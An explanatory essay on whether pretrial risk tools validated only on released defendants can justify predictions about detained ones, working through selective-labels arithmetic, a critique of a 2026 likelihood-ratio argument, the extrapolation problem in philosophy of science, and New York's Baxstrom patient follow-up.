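# Can risk tools validated on released defendants justify predictions about detained defendants?

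## Pretrial risk tools and the missing outcomes of detained defendants

Pretrial detention means holding an accused person in jail between arrest and trial. In the United States, a judge or magistrate decides on it soon after the arrest. The judge can release the defendant without conditions, release them with conditions such as supervision, set a money bail amount, or detain them (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*). The defendant is still legally innocent, and the judge has to weigh that against the chance that they will miss court or commit a new crime if released.

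Pretrial detention rules differ from state to state. Under the federal Bail Reform Act, a judge can detain someone as dangerous only after finding, by clear and convincing evidence, that no condition of release would reasonably assure the safety of other people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) cites an old survey in which federal judges put "clear and convincing" at about a 75% probability on average, but courts have never settled how likely a future crime must be to justify detention. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) reports that more than two-thirds of the people in American jails are awaiting trial. Some are there because a judge thought them dangerous, and others because they could not pay bail.

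Many courts now give judges a risk tool, a statistical formula that scores a defendant's chance of missing court or being rearrested if released. According to Pollanen, these tools score over a million defendants a year, and by a 2019 count that Liu and colleagues cite, more than 60% of the US population lived in places that used them. Researchers check the tools against what released defendants went on to do. Defendants who stayed in jail had no chance to miss court or commit a crime outside, so no one can observe whether the predictions about them were right. Pollanen argues that this gap leaves the tools' defenders with a dilemma, because either judges already know what the score would add or the score is inaccurate where courts apply it.

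### What goes into a risk tool and what comes out

The most widely adopted tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and offers for free. Its nine inputs come almost entirely from court and police records. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide from the project that trains courts to use the tool, lists them: age at arrest, whether the current offence is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. The PSA produces a score from 1 to 6 for missing court, another for any new arrest, and a yes-or-no violence flag. Here and below, "flag" means a tool's "high risk" label.

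On the missed-court scale of the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016), a defendant gets 1 point for a pending charge, 1 for an earlier conviction and 2 for one missed hearing last year. A fixed table converts the total, 4 out of a possible 7, to a 1-to-6 scale. The defendant's job, the strength of the evidence and what the victim told the police do not affect the score.

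COMPAS, a commercial product of Northpointe (now Equivant), uses more personal information. Its failure-to-appear scale runs from 1 to 10, and Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) defines 1–4 as low risk, 5–7 as medium and 8–10 as high. The scale gives heavy weight to earlier missed court dates, unstable housing and general criminal involvement.

The PSA and the COMPAS pretrial scale were both developed using data on released defendants. According to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*, the PSA's factors suggest a person's prospects based on how others with similar factors behaved while on release. Its developers had about 750,000 cases from some 300 jurisdictions. The COMPAS sample consisted of 2,831 felony defendants in Kent County, Michigan, whom the court system had assessed and then released, most of them under supervision (Stanford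 Law School, *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet*, 2019). The PSA's sample is some 260 times larger, but it is still limited to released defendants.

### How validation measures accuracy

Validating a risk tool means checking its predictions against observed outcomes. A researcher takes past cases, finds or computes each defendant's score, keeps only the defendants who were released before trial, and looks up whether they missed court or were arrested again.

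In a hypothetical court, judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and detain the other 300. Police later rearrest 28 of the 700 released defendants for a violent offence. The tool flags 150 of the released defendants, including 18 of the 28 who are rearrested, and 150 of the detained defendants.

| Group | Rearrested for violence | Not rearrested | Outcome unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, flagged | 18 | 132 | 0 | 150 |
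| Released, not flagged | 10 | 540 | 0 | 550 |
| Detained, flagged | – | – | 150 | 150 |
| Detained, not flagged | – | – | 150 | 150 |

A validation study of this court would use the top two rows only. From them it could report four measures.

The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome. Among released defendants, it is 28 out of 700, or 4%. This is realistic, since Pollanen gives 2% to 5% as the usual range for violent felony rearrest before trial. Rearrest for any reason is far more common, at 20% to 30%.

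The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of flagged people who would have the outcome if released. Here 18 of the 150 flagged defendants had it, so the PPV is 12%. This is the number a judge would most like to know about a flagged defendant. The flag is informative, because 12% is three times the base rate, but 88 of every 100 flagged people would not have the outcome.

The likelihood ratio, or LR, is how many times likelier a flag is for people who will have the outcome than for people who will not. The tool flagged 18 of the 28 who were violent (64.3%) and 132 of the 672 who were not (19.6%). Dividing the first share by the second gives an LR of about 3.3, inside the range of 2 to 6 that Pollanen finds for current tools. The LR and the base rate together fix the PPV:

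PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − base rate) / base rate) × (1 / LR))

With a base rate of 4%, the fraction in the middle of the formula is 0.96/0.04, or 24. Dividing that by the LR of 3.27 gives about 7.3, so the PPV is 1/8.3, or 12% again. Rare outcomes are harder to predict because the PPV falls with the base rate. At the same LR, a base rate of 2% gives a PPV of about 6%.

The AUC is the chance that the tool scores a random person with the outcome above a random person without it. A useless tool gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. In the invented court, there are 28 × 672 = 18,816 possible pairs of one violent and one non-violent released defendant. The tool ranks the violent defendant higher in 9,720 pairs and gives both defendants the same label in 7,776. Each tied pair counts as half, so the AUC is about 0.72.

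Validation reports usually lead with the AUC, which measures how well a tool ranks people by risk. The AUC does not change when the outcome becomes rarer, but the PPV, the share of flagged people who have the outcome, falls. A tool with a respectable AUC can therefore be wrong about most of the people it flags. Pollanen gives the example of a tool with an AUC of 0.70, whose PPV is roughly 70% where half of all people have the outcome, 25% where a tenth do, and 10% where 3% do.

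### What the released cannot reveal

All four measures describe only the 700 people who were released, but the court scores all 1,000. Whether the results also hold for the other 300 depends on how the 700 came to be released. Some notation helps state this condition exactly.

Let X be the recorded data the tool receives, such as age and past convictions, and let U be what a judge sees or hears that is not in that data. Let R be the release decision, with R = 1 for release and R = 0 for detention. Let Y be the outcome if released, with Y = 1 if the defendant would be rearrested for a violent offense and Y = 0 if not. Every defendant has a Y, including those in jail, but we observe it only when R = 1.

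Court files usually record an outcome for detained defendants, which hides the fact that nobody observed what they would have done if released. *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021) defines the recorded outcome as the product of the release decision and the defendant's true potential for misconduct. For anyone in jail the product is zero, whatever the person would have done outside. In the Pennsylvania data that Steging and Zbiegień analysed, which cover 90,732 cases from 2016 to 2020, only 0.01% of defendants denied bail failed to appear, typically because of an escape or a death. Anyone who took these records literally would conclude that the defendants judges trusted least were the most likely to appear in court.

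The name for data of this kind is selective labels: a past decision, such as a judge's release order, determines whose outcome is recorded. What a court wants from a tool is the probability of Y among everyone with record X, written P(Y = 1 | X). What the data supply, as De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out, is P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1), the same probability among the released. The two are connected by a plain weighted average:

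P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | X, R = 1) × P(R = 1 | X) + P(Y = 1 | X, R = 0) × P(R = 0 | X)

Three of the four terms on the right can come from court records. The third, the risk of the people the judge detained, cannot.

We could fill in the missing term by assuming that, among people with the same X, release is unrelated to Y. Detained and released defendants with the same record would then have the same risk, so the missing term would equal the first one and released defendants could represent everyone. The assumption would hold if judges chose at random among defendants with identical records, or if they knew nothing relevant beyond the record.

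Judges know more than what is in the record. APPR itself says that they typically have the facts of the case, the strength of the evidence, and details of family ties, employment, housing, mental health and drug use. They may also read the arresting officer's report and hear from lawyers and victims. If any of this information is related to the outcome and the judge acts on it, release depends on U, and U is related to Y. Released and detained people with the same X then no longer have the same risk, so the assumption fails. According to *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022), ignoring such private information leads to inaccurate predictions and misleading evaluations.

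In one version of the invented court, all 300 flagged defendants have identical records, but in 100 of the cases the victim reports a new threat. The judges detain all 100 of those defendants, and 50 of the other 200 for reasons unrelated to risk. If released, 40% of the defendants with a reported threat would be rearrested for violence, compared with 12% of the others. The 150 released defendants then have 18 rearrests, as in the table, and the 150 detained defendants would have had 46. The flag's true PPV is 64 out of 300, or 21%, but a validation study would still report 12%.

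The detained defendants could also be no riskier than the released ones. Suppose the judges had set the same bail for all 300, and 150 stayed in jail only because they could not pay it. If poverty were unrelated to violence, the PPV would be 12% for the whole group. If those who could not pay were safer, with a 6% risk, it would be 9%. The data on released defendants would be the same in each of these scenarios, so no analysis of those data alone can show which one is true.

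More data about each defendant would help, because anything a court records moves from U to X. But defendants with each kind of record must also have some chance of release, and this second condition can fail even when everything is recorded. De-Arteaga and colleagues give the example of New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder, or for breaking a domestic violence protective order, may be ineligible for release. If judges always detain a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind to learn from. The tool will still produce a score for a defendant of that kind, but the score is extrapolated from other kinds of defendants and hasn't been tested on this one.

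### How far apart the possible answers are

Even without any assumption about detained defendants, the data rule some answers out. Filling in the missing outcomes in the two most extreme ways gives bounds, which are the lowest and highest values of a quantity that fit the observed data.

If none of the 300 detained defendants would have had a violent rearrest, the court's base rate is 28 out of 1,000, or 2.8%. If all of them would have, it is 328 out of 1,000, or 32.8%. The flag's PPV has a similar range. The tool flagged 300 people, 18 of whom are known to have had a violent rearrest. Of the 150 flagged people who were detained, anywhere from 0 to 150 would have had one if released, so the PPV lies between 18/300 (6%) and 168/300 (56%).

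The range for the base rate is 30 percentage points wide because the judges detained 30% of defendants. The range for the PPV is 50 points wide because they detained 50% of flagged defendants. The flag is therefore harder to check when judges detain most of the people the tool flags. If a court released 95% of its flagged defendants, the range for its PPV would be five points wide.

The LR and the AUC also vary widely depending on the unknown outcomes of detained defendants. In the worst case for the tool, every unflagged person in jail was dangerous and every flagged one was harmless. The LR is then about 0.3, meaning that a flag would indicate lower risk, and the AUC is 0.38. In the best case, the reverse is true, and the values are 5.9 and 0.89. Neither extreme is plausible, but narrowing the range requires an assumption, which readers should be told.

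Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways of handling the missing outcomes and stated the assumptions behind each. Four came from earlier work, and the fifth, their own, counts every detention as a failure. They were predicting missed court dates, but the same five methods can be applied to the invented court if we simplify X to the flag alone.

| What the analyst does with the detained | What this assumes | Base rate | PPV |
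|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the recorded "no failure" | All would have behaved if released | 2.8% | 6% |
| Counts every detention as a failure | None would have behaved | 32.8% | 56% |
| Drops them | They are a random sample of defendants | 4.0% | 12% |
| Drops them, and gives more weight to released people who resemble them | The record holds everything that drove release | 4.9% | 12% |
| Copies outcomes from the most similar released people | Similar records mean similar risk | 4.9% | 12% |

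The first two rows are the bounds themselves, so they are poor guesses, although analysts use the first whenever they train a model on court files as they stand. The last three agree on the PPV because each assumes, in its own way, that U does not matter, so their agreement is not evidence that 12% is right. In the Pennsylvania data, the choice among the five methods sometimes changed a model's predictions more than the choice of model did. Steging and Zbiegień could not test the methods on detained defendants, whose true outcomes are unknown.

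The same missing outcomes make it hard to compare tools with judges. Suppose the invented court detained everyone the tool flagged and released everyone else. It would release 700 people, just as the judges did. The judges also released 550 of these people, who account for 10 violent rearrests. The judges detained the other 150, who could add anywhere from 0 to 150 rearrests. The tool's total is therefore between 10 and 160, compared with 28 for the judges. The uncertainty comes only from defendants the judges detained and the tool would release, because outcomes are known for everyone the judges released, including those the tool would detain.

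The term "selective labels" comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017), which used bail as its leading example and proposed a partial solution, called contraction, that uses differences between judges. The problem is much older than the name and arises wherever a decision prevents an outcome from being observed. De-Arteaga and colleagues found this problem at a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where the county could see whether a child later went into care only if a call worker had referred the case for investigation.

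Lending is perhaps the clearest case. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a company that wanted to automate small loans. When loan officers had approved an application that the new system would have refused, repayment records showed who was right. But when the officers had refused an application that the system would have approved, there was no loan, and so no record of whether the applicant would have repaid it.

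## The dilemma as stated in a 2026 analysis of violence flags

Pollanen, of Trent University in Canada, wrote *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* for the 2026 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency. Most of the paper argues that, even if a court could observe every outcome, a flag for a rare event would usually be wrong unless it were far more selective than the flags courts use now. Near the end, he presents the dilemma in response to the objection that detained people may be more dangerous than the data suggest. The dilemma depends on his argument about rare events.

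### Why a flag for a rare event is usually wrong

Let π be the base rate, s the share of people with the outcome whom the tool flags, and q the share of people without the outcome whom it flags. The LR is s/q. Flagged people with the outcome make up a share sπ of all defendants, and flagged people without it make up q(1 − π). The PPV is therefore

PPV = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

Dividing the top and bottom by sπ gives the formula used for the invented court, PPV = 1 / (1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1/LR)).

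At a base rate of 3%, the odds of a violent rearrest are 3 to 97. A flag multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio (LR), so an LR of 4 makes them 12 to 97, which is a probability of 12/109, or 11%.

Solving for the LR shows how selective a flag must be to reach a chosen PPV, written α:

required LR = (α / (1 − α)) × ((1 − π) / π)

For a PPV of 50%, the first fraction is 1, so the required LR equals the odds against the outcome. At a 3% base rate, the required LR is 97/3, or about 32. Pollanen tabulates the required values for base rates of 10% and below, and the 20% row here uses the same formula.

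| Base rate | LR needed for 25% PPV | LR needed for 50% PPV | LR needed for 75% PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.3 | 4 | 12 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 9 | 27 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 |
| 3% | 10.8 | 32 | 97 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 |

Pollanen calculated only one LR directly, from data on COMPAS. For the rest of his range of 2 to 6, he relies on published AUCs. A review of 19 instruments found a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and a statewide study of the PSA in Kentucky found AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66. An AUC of 0.70 generally corresponds to an LR below 5 at the cutoffs courts use. A court could raise the LR by flagging only the most extreme scores, but it would then flag very few people and miss most of those who go on to commit violence.

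Recalibration, which adjusts a tool's stated probabilities to match observed frequencies, doesn't help either. It leaves defendants in the same order, so the same people stay above the cutoff and the LR does not change.

Pollanen uses the 50% target as a reference point, by analogy with "more likely than not" in civil law, and does not claim that detention law requires it. Readers who prefer another threshold can use another column. He restates the PPV as a "number needed to detain", which is 1 divided by the PPV. At an LR of 4 and a 3% base rate, a court would detain nine flagged people to prevent one violent offense, if detention does prevent it.

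### The Broward County figures

The COMPAS data come from the news organization ProPublica. Its reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff of Broward County, Florida, kept the 11,757 scored before trial, and matched them to later criminal records (*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). Pollanen used a file of 4,743 of these people, 17.3% of whom had a violent rearrest. The "high risk" flag was applied to 39.6% of those with a violent rearrest and 9.2% of the rest, which gives an LR of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8) and a PPV of 47%. At a base rate of 3%, which is closer to the usual figure for violent felonies before trial, the same LR gives a PPV of about 12%.

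The 47% is probably too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found a mistake in how ProPublica built its two-year files. ProPublica kept people who had not reoffended only if it could follow them for two years, but kept people who had reoffended regardless of follow-up time. In the file for all offenses, this added 998 reoffenders and raised the two-year rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it lowered the PPV from 61% to 52%, but the false positive rate did not change and the share of reoffenders caught barely did, so the LR was about 1.9 either way. Barenstein reports the same flaw in the violence file but did not recompute its figures. If the error has the same effect there, the 17.3% and the 47% are too high, but the LR of 4.3 would still roughly hold, as would the 12% projection, which uses only the LR.

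The LR also depends on which scores count as a flag. In ProPublica's table for the violence score, a medium or high score counts as a flag. The table covers 6,454 people, 11.4% of whom were rearrested for a violent offense. The flag has an LR of 1.89 and a PPV of 20%. At a 3% base rate, the same LR would give a PPV of under 6%.

The Broward data are also not a clean sample of people on pretrial release. ProPublica counted two years at liberty, excluding time in custody, so a person held until trial could still enter the data through what they did afterward. Judges also had the scores, which the county used mainly to decide on release.

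### The objection and Pollanen's three replies

The 3% base rate comes from released defendants. If judges detain the most dangerous people, the true rate among all defendants is higher, and a tool needs a lower likelihood ratio than the table shows. Pollanen calls this the strongest objection to his analysis.

He first replies that a judge needs to know the probability of violence if this defendant is released, given what the court knows at the hearing, and that rearrest rates among released defendants estimate "precisely" this. In the next sentence he says that applying a tool to a broader population requires "transportability assumptions", meaning that a result from one group holds in another. Both statements can hold only if released and detained people with the same record carry the same risk. He then contradicts that assumption by saying that released people are plausibly the safer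 group.

A higher true base rate would make Pollanen's analysis less conservative, not "more conservative" as he writes. A conservative estimate errs against the author's own conclusion. If the true rate is 6%, the LR needed for a 50% PPV is about 16, not 32, so using the rate among released defendants overstates the required LR and errs in favor of his conclusion.

In a second reply, Pollanen cites Dobbie, Goldin and Yang's estimate that releasing marginal defendants raised violent crime by about half a percentage point, and points out that even doubling the base rate to 6% leaves the required LR far above 6. Doubling is a generous allowance, because in a court that detains 30% of defendants and sees a 3% rate among those it releases, an overall rate of 6% means that 13% of the detained would have a violent rearrest if released. But the estimate covers only marginal defendants, about whom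 judges disagree, so it is weak evidence about people whom every judge would detain.

The third reply is the dilemma. If detained people are "vastly more dangerous" than released ones, Pollanen writes, then judges are already finding the dangerous people without the algorithm. And if the algorithm can't outperform judges on released people, whose outcomes are visible, there is no reason to trust it on detained people, whose outcomes are not. The tool is therefore either informationally redundant or inaccurate. He gives the argument one short paragraph, which leaves several steps unstated. Filled in as favorably as possible, it goes like this:

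1. Detained defendants are either much more dangerous than released ones or they are not.
2. If they are, judges have found the dangerous people without the tool.
3. If judges have found the dangerous people without the tool, the tool adds nothing.
4. If detained defendants are not much more dangerous, violent rearrest would be about as rare among them as among the released.
5. Where violent rearrest is that rare, a flag with an LR of 2 to 6 is wrong most of the time.
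6. So the tool either adds nothing or is wrong most of the time.

Step 5 is arithmetic, and the problems are in the other steps. At a base rate of 5% and an LR of 6, the most favorable values in Pollanen's ranges, the PPV is 24%.

Step 2 depends on where the data come from. In a court that already uses a tool, judges may have detained people partly because of their scores, which would partly explain a dangerous jail population. Only data from judges who had not seen a score could show that judges can identify dangerous defendants without one.

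### What it means for a tool to add nothing

A score is redundant given the judge's information if P(Y = 1 | X, U, score) = P(Y = 1 | X, U), where X is the record and U is what the judge knows beyond it. Any tool whose inputs the judge can see, such as the PSA, meets this condition, because the score is calculated from X. A calculator is redundant in the same way for anyone who can see the numbers, but it still helps them add correctly. Similarly, a score can help a judge who knows a defendant's age and past convictions but may not know how much each one matters.

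A score can also be redundant given only the judge's decision, R. In that case P(Y = 1 | R, score) = P(Y = 1 | R), so flagged and unflagged defendants who received the same decision are equally risky. This is a much stronger claim, and validation data can test it only for released defendants. If it held for them, their LR would be 1, but Pollanen's range for current tools, which comes from people at liberty, is 2 to 6.

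The practical question is whether seeing the score would change a judge's own estimate of the risk and make it more accurate. Court files can't show this because judges record their decisions but not the probabilities they had in mind.

Judges can also be right on average while the tool still adds useful information. Suppose that in the invented court, 45 of the 300 detained people would have been rearrested for a violent offense if released.

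| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 18 of 150 (12%) | 10 of 550 (1.8%) | 28 of 700 (4%) |
| Detained | 39 of 150 (26%) | 6 of 150 (4%) | 45 of 300 (15%) |

These judges are good at their job. The people they detained have, on average, nearly four times the risk of violent rearrest of the people they released. But 150 of the detained people have a 4% risk, while 150 of the released people have a 12% risk. Swapping these two groups would have kept the number of people detained the same and reduced violent rearrests from 28 to 16.

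The swap would instead raise the number of violent rearrests from 28 to 32 if the released row stayed the same but 23 of the 45 dangerous detainees were flagged and 22 were unflagged. This could happen if judges had detained the unflagged people because of something outside the record, such as a threat to a witness. The tool would then add nothing among the detained, as step 3 claims. The validation data and the judges' average success would be the same in both cases, so the judges' average success can't establish that the tool is redundant.

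### Outperforming judges on the released

In the question about trust, Pollanen assumes that a tool and a judge can be compared on released defendants. We can score the judge in the same way as the tool by treating a detention order as the judge's flag. Among the 700 released people in the invented court, the judges flagged none of the 28 who were violent and none of the 672 who were not. Their LR is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Every released person received the same decision, so the judges' decisions on this group can't be compared with the tool's scores.

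Release conditions offer a rough substitute, since a judge who orders close supervision presumably sees more risk than one who orders none. But the supervision may prevent offenses, which would make a judge's accurate assessment look wrong. A researcher could also ask judges to write down a probability before seeing the score. Pollanen cites no such test, so "cannot outperform" remains a supposition in his argument. He cites a study by Megan Stevenson which found that adopting the PSA had little effect on detention rates, and suggests that judges may sense how little the flags tell them. Judges may instead be ignoring useful information, and detention rates can't show which explanation is correct.

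Pollanen notes that the formula also applies to judges. The good judges in the table above have an LR of about 2.2, in the same range as the tools. Although they "successfully" found the dangerous people, 255 of the 300 people they detained (85%) would not have had a violent rearrest.

### Cases in between

Steps 1 and 4 treat "not vastly more dangerous" as if it meant "about as safe as the released", but detained people could be considerably more dangerous than released people without being vastly more dangerous. The next table gives the PPV of a flag among detained people for several possible base rates in that group.

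| Base rate among the detained | PPV at LR 2 | PPV at LR 4 | PPV at LR 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 11% | 16% |
| 6% | 11% | 20% | 28% |
| 12% | 21% | 35% | 45% |
| 20% | 33% | 50% | 60% |

In the 12% row, an LR of 4 could come from a tool that flags 40% of people who would be violent and 10% of those who would not, which is close to Pollanen's Broward figures. Of 1,000 detained people, 120 would have a violent rearrest. The tool would flag 48 of them, along with 88 of the other 880. So 35% of flagged people would be violent, compared with 8% of unflagged people. The judges have sorted defendants reasonably well, but the tool sorts them further, so it is not redundant. Whether it is "inaccurate" depends on the threshold. Pollanen could call it inaccurate because 35% is below 50%, but his argument would then rest on that benchmark, which he offers only as a point of reference.

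At a base rate of 20%, the flag reaches 50% and also passes his benchmark. The tool is not redundant, because an LR of 4 among the detained means that the flag separates the dangerous from the harmless in that group. Redundancy requires an LR near 1 among the detained, while the charge of inaccuracy depends on an LR of 2 to 6. No validation on released defendants has measured which is right.

This helps the tool's defenders only if the LR carries over from released to detained people, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. Judges rely on much of the same record as the tool, so they tend to detain the people it would flag. In the invented court, half of the detained are flagged, compared with about a fifth of the released. If 12% of the 300 detained people would be violent, even flagging all 36 of them would give a PPV of only 24% (36 out of 150) and an LR of 2.3, so an LR of 4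 is impossible in that group. The more closely judges' decisions already follow the facts behind a flag, the less the flag can distinguish among the people they detain.

Another of Pollanen's theorems, the Surveillance Ceiling, supports the same conclusion. He considers a tool that flags anyone with enough entries on their record, and two groups with equal rates of violence, one of which police watch more closely. Harmless people in that group collect more entries, so the tool flags more of them. In his worked example, the flag catches 62.4% of violent people in both groups, but the share of harmless people it flags rises from 1.1% to 14.8% in the closely watched group, so the LR falls from 56.7 to 4.2. The Broward data fit this pattern, though they don't prove the cause. Black defendants there had 1.8 times as many risk factors on average as white defendants, and 2.9 times the false positive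 rate for violence. Pollanen developed the theorem to describe over-policed communities, but it should apply to jails too. If judges detain people with long records, harmless people in jail will have longer records than harmless people outside, and the tool will wrongly flag a larger share of them.

### A stronger version of the argument

The dilemma works better if it is about individual decisions instead of two groups. A flag can change a decision only by leading a judge to detain a defendant they would otherwise release. Validation studies do observe the defendants judges would otherwise release, and among them a flag is usually wrong. In the invented court, detaining the 150 flagged people whom judges released would prevent 18 violent rearrests and jail 132 people who would not have been rearrested for violence.

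This version requires no assumption about how dangerous detained defendants are. It also makes sense of Pollanen's claim that released defendants supply the relevant rate, which is true when the question is whether a flag should turn a release into a detention. It does require that the judges in the data had not seen the flags. If they had, they probably released flagged people only when something else reassured them, and the PPV among those people would understate the risk of flagged defendants in general.

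The argument does not cover the opposite use of a tool, which is to persuade a judge to release someone they would have detained. Pollanen limits his conclusions to high-confidence detention decisions and does not rule out other uses. But the missing outcomes matter most when a tool is used to argue for release, because the low rearrest rate of unflagged people comes entirely from those whom judges were willing to release. Defenders of this use could argue that most of the 150 unflagged people in the invented jail could safely go home, but they would be extrapolating that rate to people whom judges detained.

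### The extrapolator's circle

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem in medical research, where scientists test substances on animals to predict their effects on people. LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two Models of Models in Biomedical Research*, argue that such an inference is reliable only if the animal and the human do not differ in any way that matters to the effect. Researchers can establish this only by studying humans, which the animal tests were meant to make unnecessary. By the time they know enough about both species to trust the inference, they probably already know most of what they hoped to learn from the animals.

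LaFollette and Shanks also consider the reply that animal tests simply work. All of the roughly thirty agents known to cause cancer in humans also cause it in rats at high doses. But in one set of tests, rats also developed cancer from 19 of 20 chemicals that were probably harmless to humans, so the LR of a positive rat test would be only about 1.05. Even a good record would support new predictions only if the chemicals already tested were representative of the rest. Similarly, validation on released defendants supports predictions about detained defendants only if the released defendants are representative of the detained ones.

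The philosopher Daniel Steel named the problem the extrapolator's circle and proposed a way out in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). Trott explains the proposal, called comparative process tracing, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. A researcher works out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in an animal, then compares the animal with humans only at the steps where they are most likely to differ. Steel's example is aflatoxin, a mold poison that causes cancer in rats but not in mice. The first stage of its metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans, but in the second stage only mice detoxify it very effectively. Researchers could therefore conclude that the rat was the better model without tracing the entire process in living people.

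Steel's method is hard to apply to a risk tool, partly because a tool doesn't describe a causal process. The PSA counts past convictions and missed court dates because they correlate with later arrests, not because a missed hearing is thought to start a process that ends in violence. Also, according to Russo (2009), in *Comparative process tracing*, Steel's central theorem supports the conclusion that a factor raises the chance of an effect in the target group. But a court needs to know how much, since it matters whether unflagged detainees have a 4% risk or a 15% risk.

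Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, objects more generally that predicting the effect of something that has never happened in the target group is harder than finding the cause of an effect already observed there. In the aflatoxin case, people had already eaten the poison and some had developed liver cancer. But if nobody has ever handed out mosquito nets in a region, its data can't show whether residents would hang them over their beds or fish with them. Pretrial detention has the same problem, since everyone in the detained group stayed in jail.

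One part of Steel's advice, to look where the groups are likely to differ, is still useful. Released and detained defendants with the same record differ because of what happened at the hearing. A researcher doesn't need to know what a detained person would have done outside to ask why the judge detained them. If most of the unflagged people in a jail are there because they could not pay a small bail, their risk may be close to that of unflagged people at liberty. If most are there because a victim reported a threat, it probably isn't. Khosrowi recommends such evidence, from interviews and local experts, but warns that people misreport their reasons and that the evidence rarely shows how large an effect will be.

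The circle is also less of a problem for courts than it seems, because a court can check a prediction on a sample of defendants. Pérez-González and Iranzo (2021), in *Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation*, argue that researchers can sometimes extrapolate without evidence about mechanisms, and sampling outcomes from the target group is the simplest way to do so. If the invented court released a random 50 of its 150 unflagged detainees, their outcomes would be evidence about the other 100 and about similar defendants in later years, so the tool would still be useful after the test. But violence is rare, so a sample of 50 would give an imprecise estimate. If 2 of the 50 had a violent rearrest, the estimated risk would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 14%. Telling a 4% risk from an 8% risk with reasonable confidence would take about 300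 such releases.

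## Psychiatric patients released from maximum security after a 1966 Supreme Court ruling

In 1966 New York had to run something close to this kind of test on patients it had confined as dangerously mentally ill. A Supreme Court ruling led the state to move 967 patients out of two maximum-security hospitals, and researchers tracked what they did over the next four and a half years. Officials had judged these patients too dangerous for an ordinary hospital, and researchers could now check that judgment, although the patients were not awaiting trial and were not chosen at random.

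### The ruling

A New York court convicted Johnnie Baxstrom of second-degree assault in 1959 and sentenced him to two and a half to three years. In 1961 a prison physician certified him as insane, and the state moved him to Dannemora, a hospital run by the prison system. His sentence ended that December, but the state kept him there. At his commitment hearing he had no lawyer, and the judge had no power to choose his hospital. The Department of Mental Hygiene had already decided, without a hearing, that he was unsuitable for an ordinary public (civil) mental hospital.

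In *Baxstrom v. Herold* (1966), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had denied Baxstrom equal protection of the laws in two ways. The state let other people it committed ask a jury to review whether they were mentally ill, and it gave them a court hearing on whether they were dangerous before sending them to a prison-run hospital. Prisoners nearing the end of a sentence got neither. The justices did not decide whether Baxstrom was dangerous.

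A month later the state began moving patients like Baxstrom to 18 civil hospitals. They had spent an average of 14 years in prisons and secure hospitals. Monahan reports in *The Prediction of Violent Criminal Behavior*, a review from the 1970s, that the civil hospitals set up secure wards and taught their staff judo. A jury granted Baxstrom's release in May 1966, and he died of epileptic seizures the next month.

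### What the patients did

Henry Steadman, a sociologist at the Department of Mental Hygiene, led the follow-up. According to his *Implications from the Baxstrom Experience*, the records of all 967 people were too bulky to code in full, so his team coded those of 199 randomly chosen men and all 47 women. In civil hospitals, 15% assaulted someone before their first release. Another 5% did so later, after a readmission or in the community. Steadman's *Employing Psychiatric Predictions of Dangerous Behavior* explains that the 20% total covers any physical attack not in self-defense, even if it caused no injury. It also reports that 24 of the 967 went back to a secure hospital. His earlier paper gives 26, but both figures are under 3%.

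By October 1970 half the patients were still in civil hospitals. Of the 246 in the sample, 121 had spent time in the community, about 28 months on average. Police arrested 21 of them (17%), and courts convicted nine, one of them for a violent offense by Monahan's count.

While the patients were in maximum security, nobody could tell which of them would have been harmless outside, because officials could credit the security for the absence of violence. Steadman argued that detention hid false positives in this way, and that mistaken releases rarely came to light either, because violence among the mentally ill was rare. Psychiatrists' record therefore looked "practically unblemished" even though they over-predicted violence.

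The occasional mistaken release was highly visible. In 1973, an Albany County judge reluctantly released John Richards because the authorities could not find the victims or witnesses of two stabbings. Within a month, police arrested him for a fatal stabbing. A local newspaper cited his case and three others in questioning whether the state's staff were qualified. It could not have reported on a patient who was locked up but would have harmed no one, because nobody could identify such a patient.

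The 20% is a PPV, so we also need a comparison group to judge whether officials could tell dangerous patients from harmless ones. Steadman used 359 patients whom psychiatrists had approved for transfer from the same two hospitals in the two years before the ruling. Only 6% of them had a recorded assault in their first four years. If we treat the refusal to transfer a patient as a flag, these figures give an LR of about 1.3. Officials had only a slight ability to pick out the violent patients, and part of it probably came from age, since the approved men were ten years older on average.

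### A score tested on people the state had held

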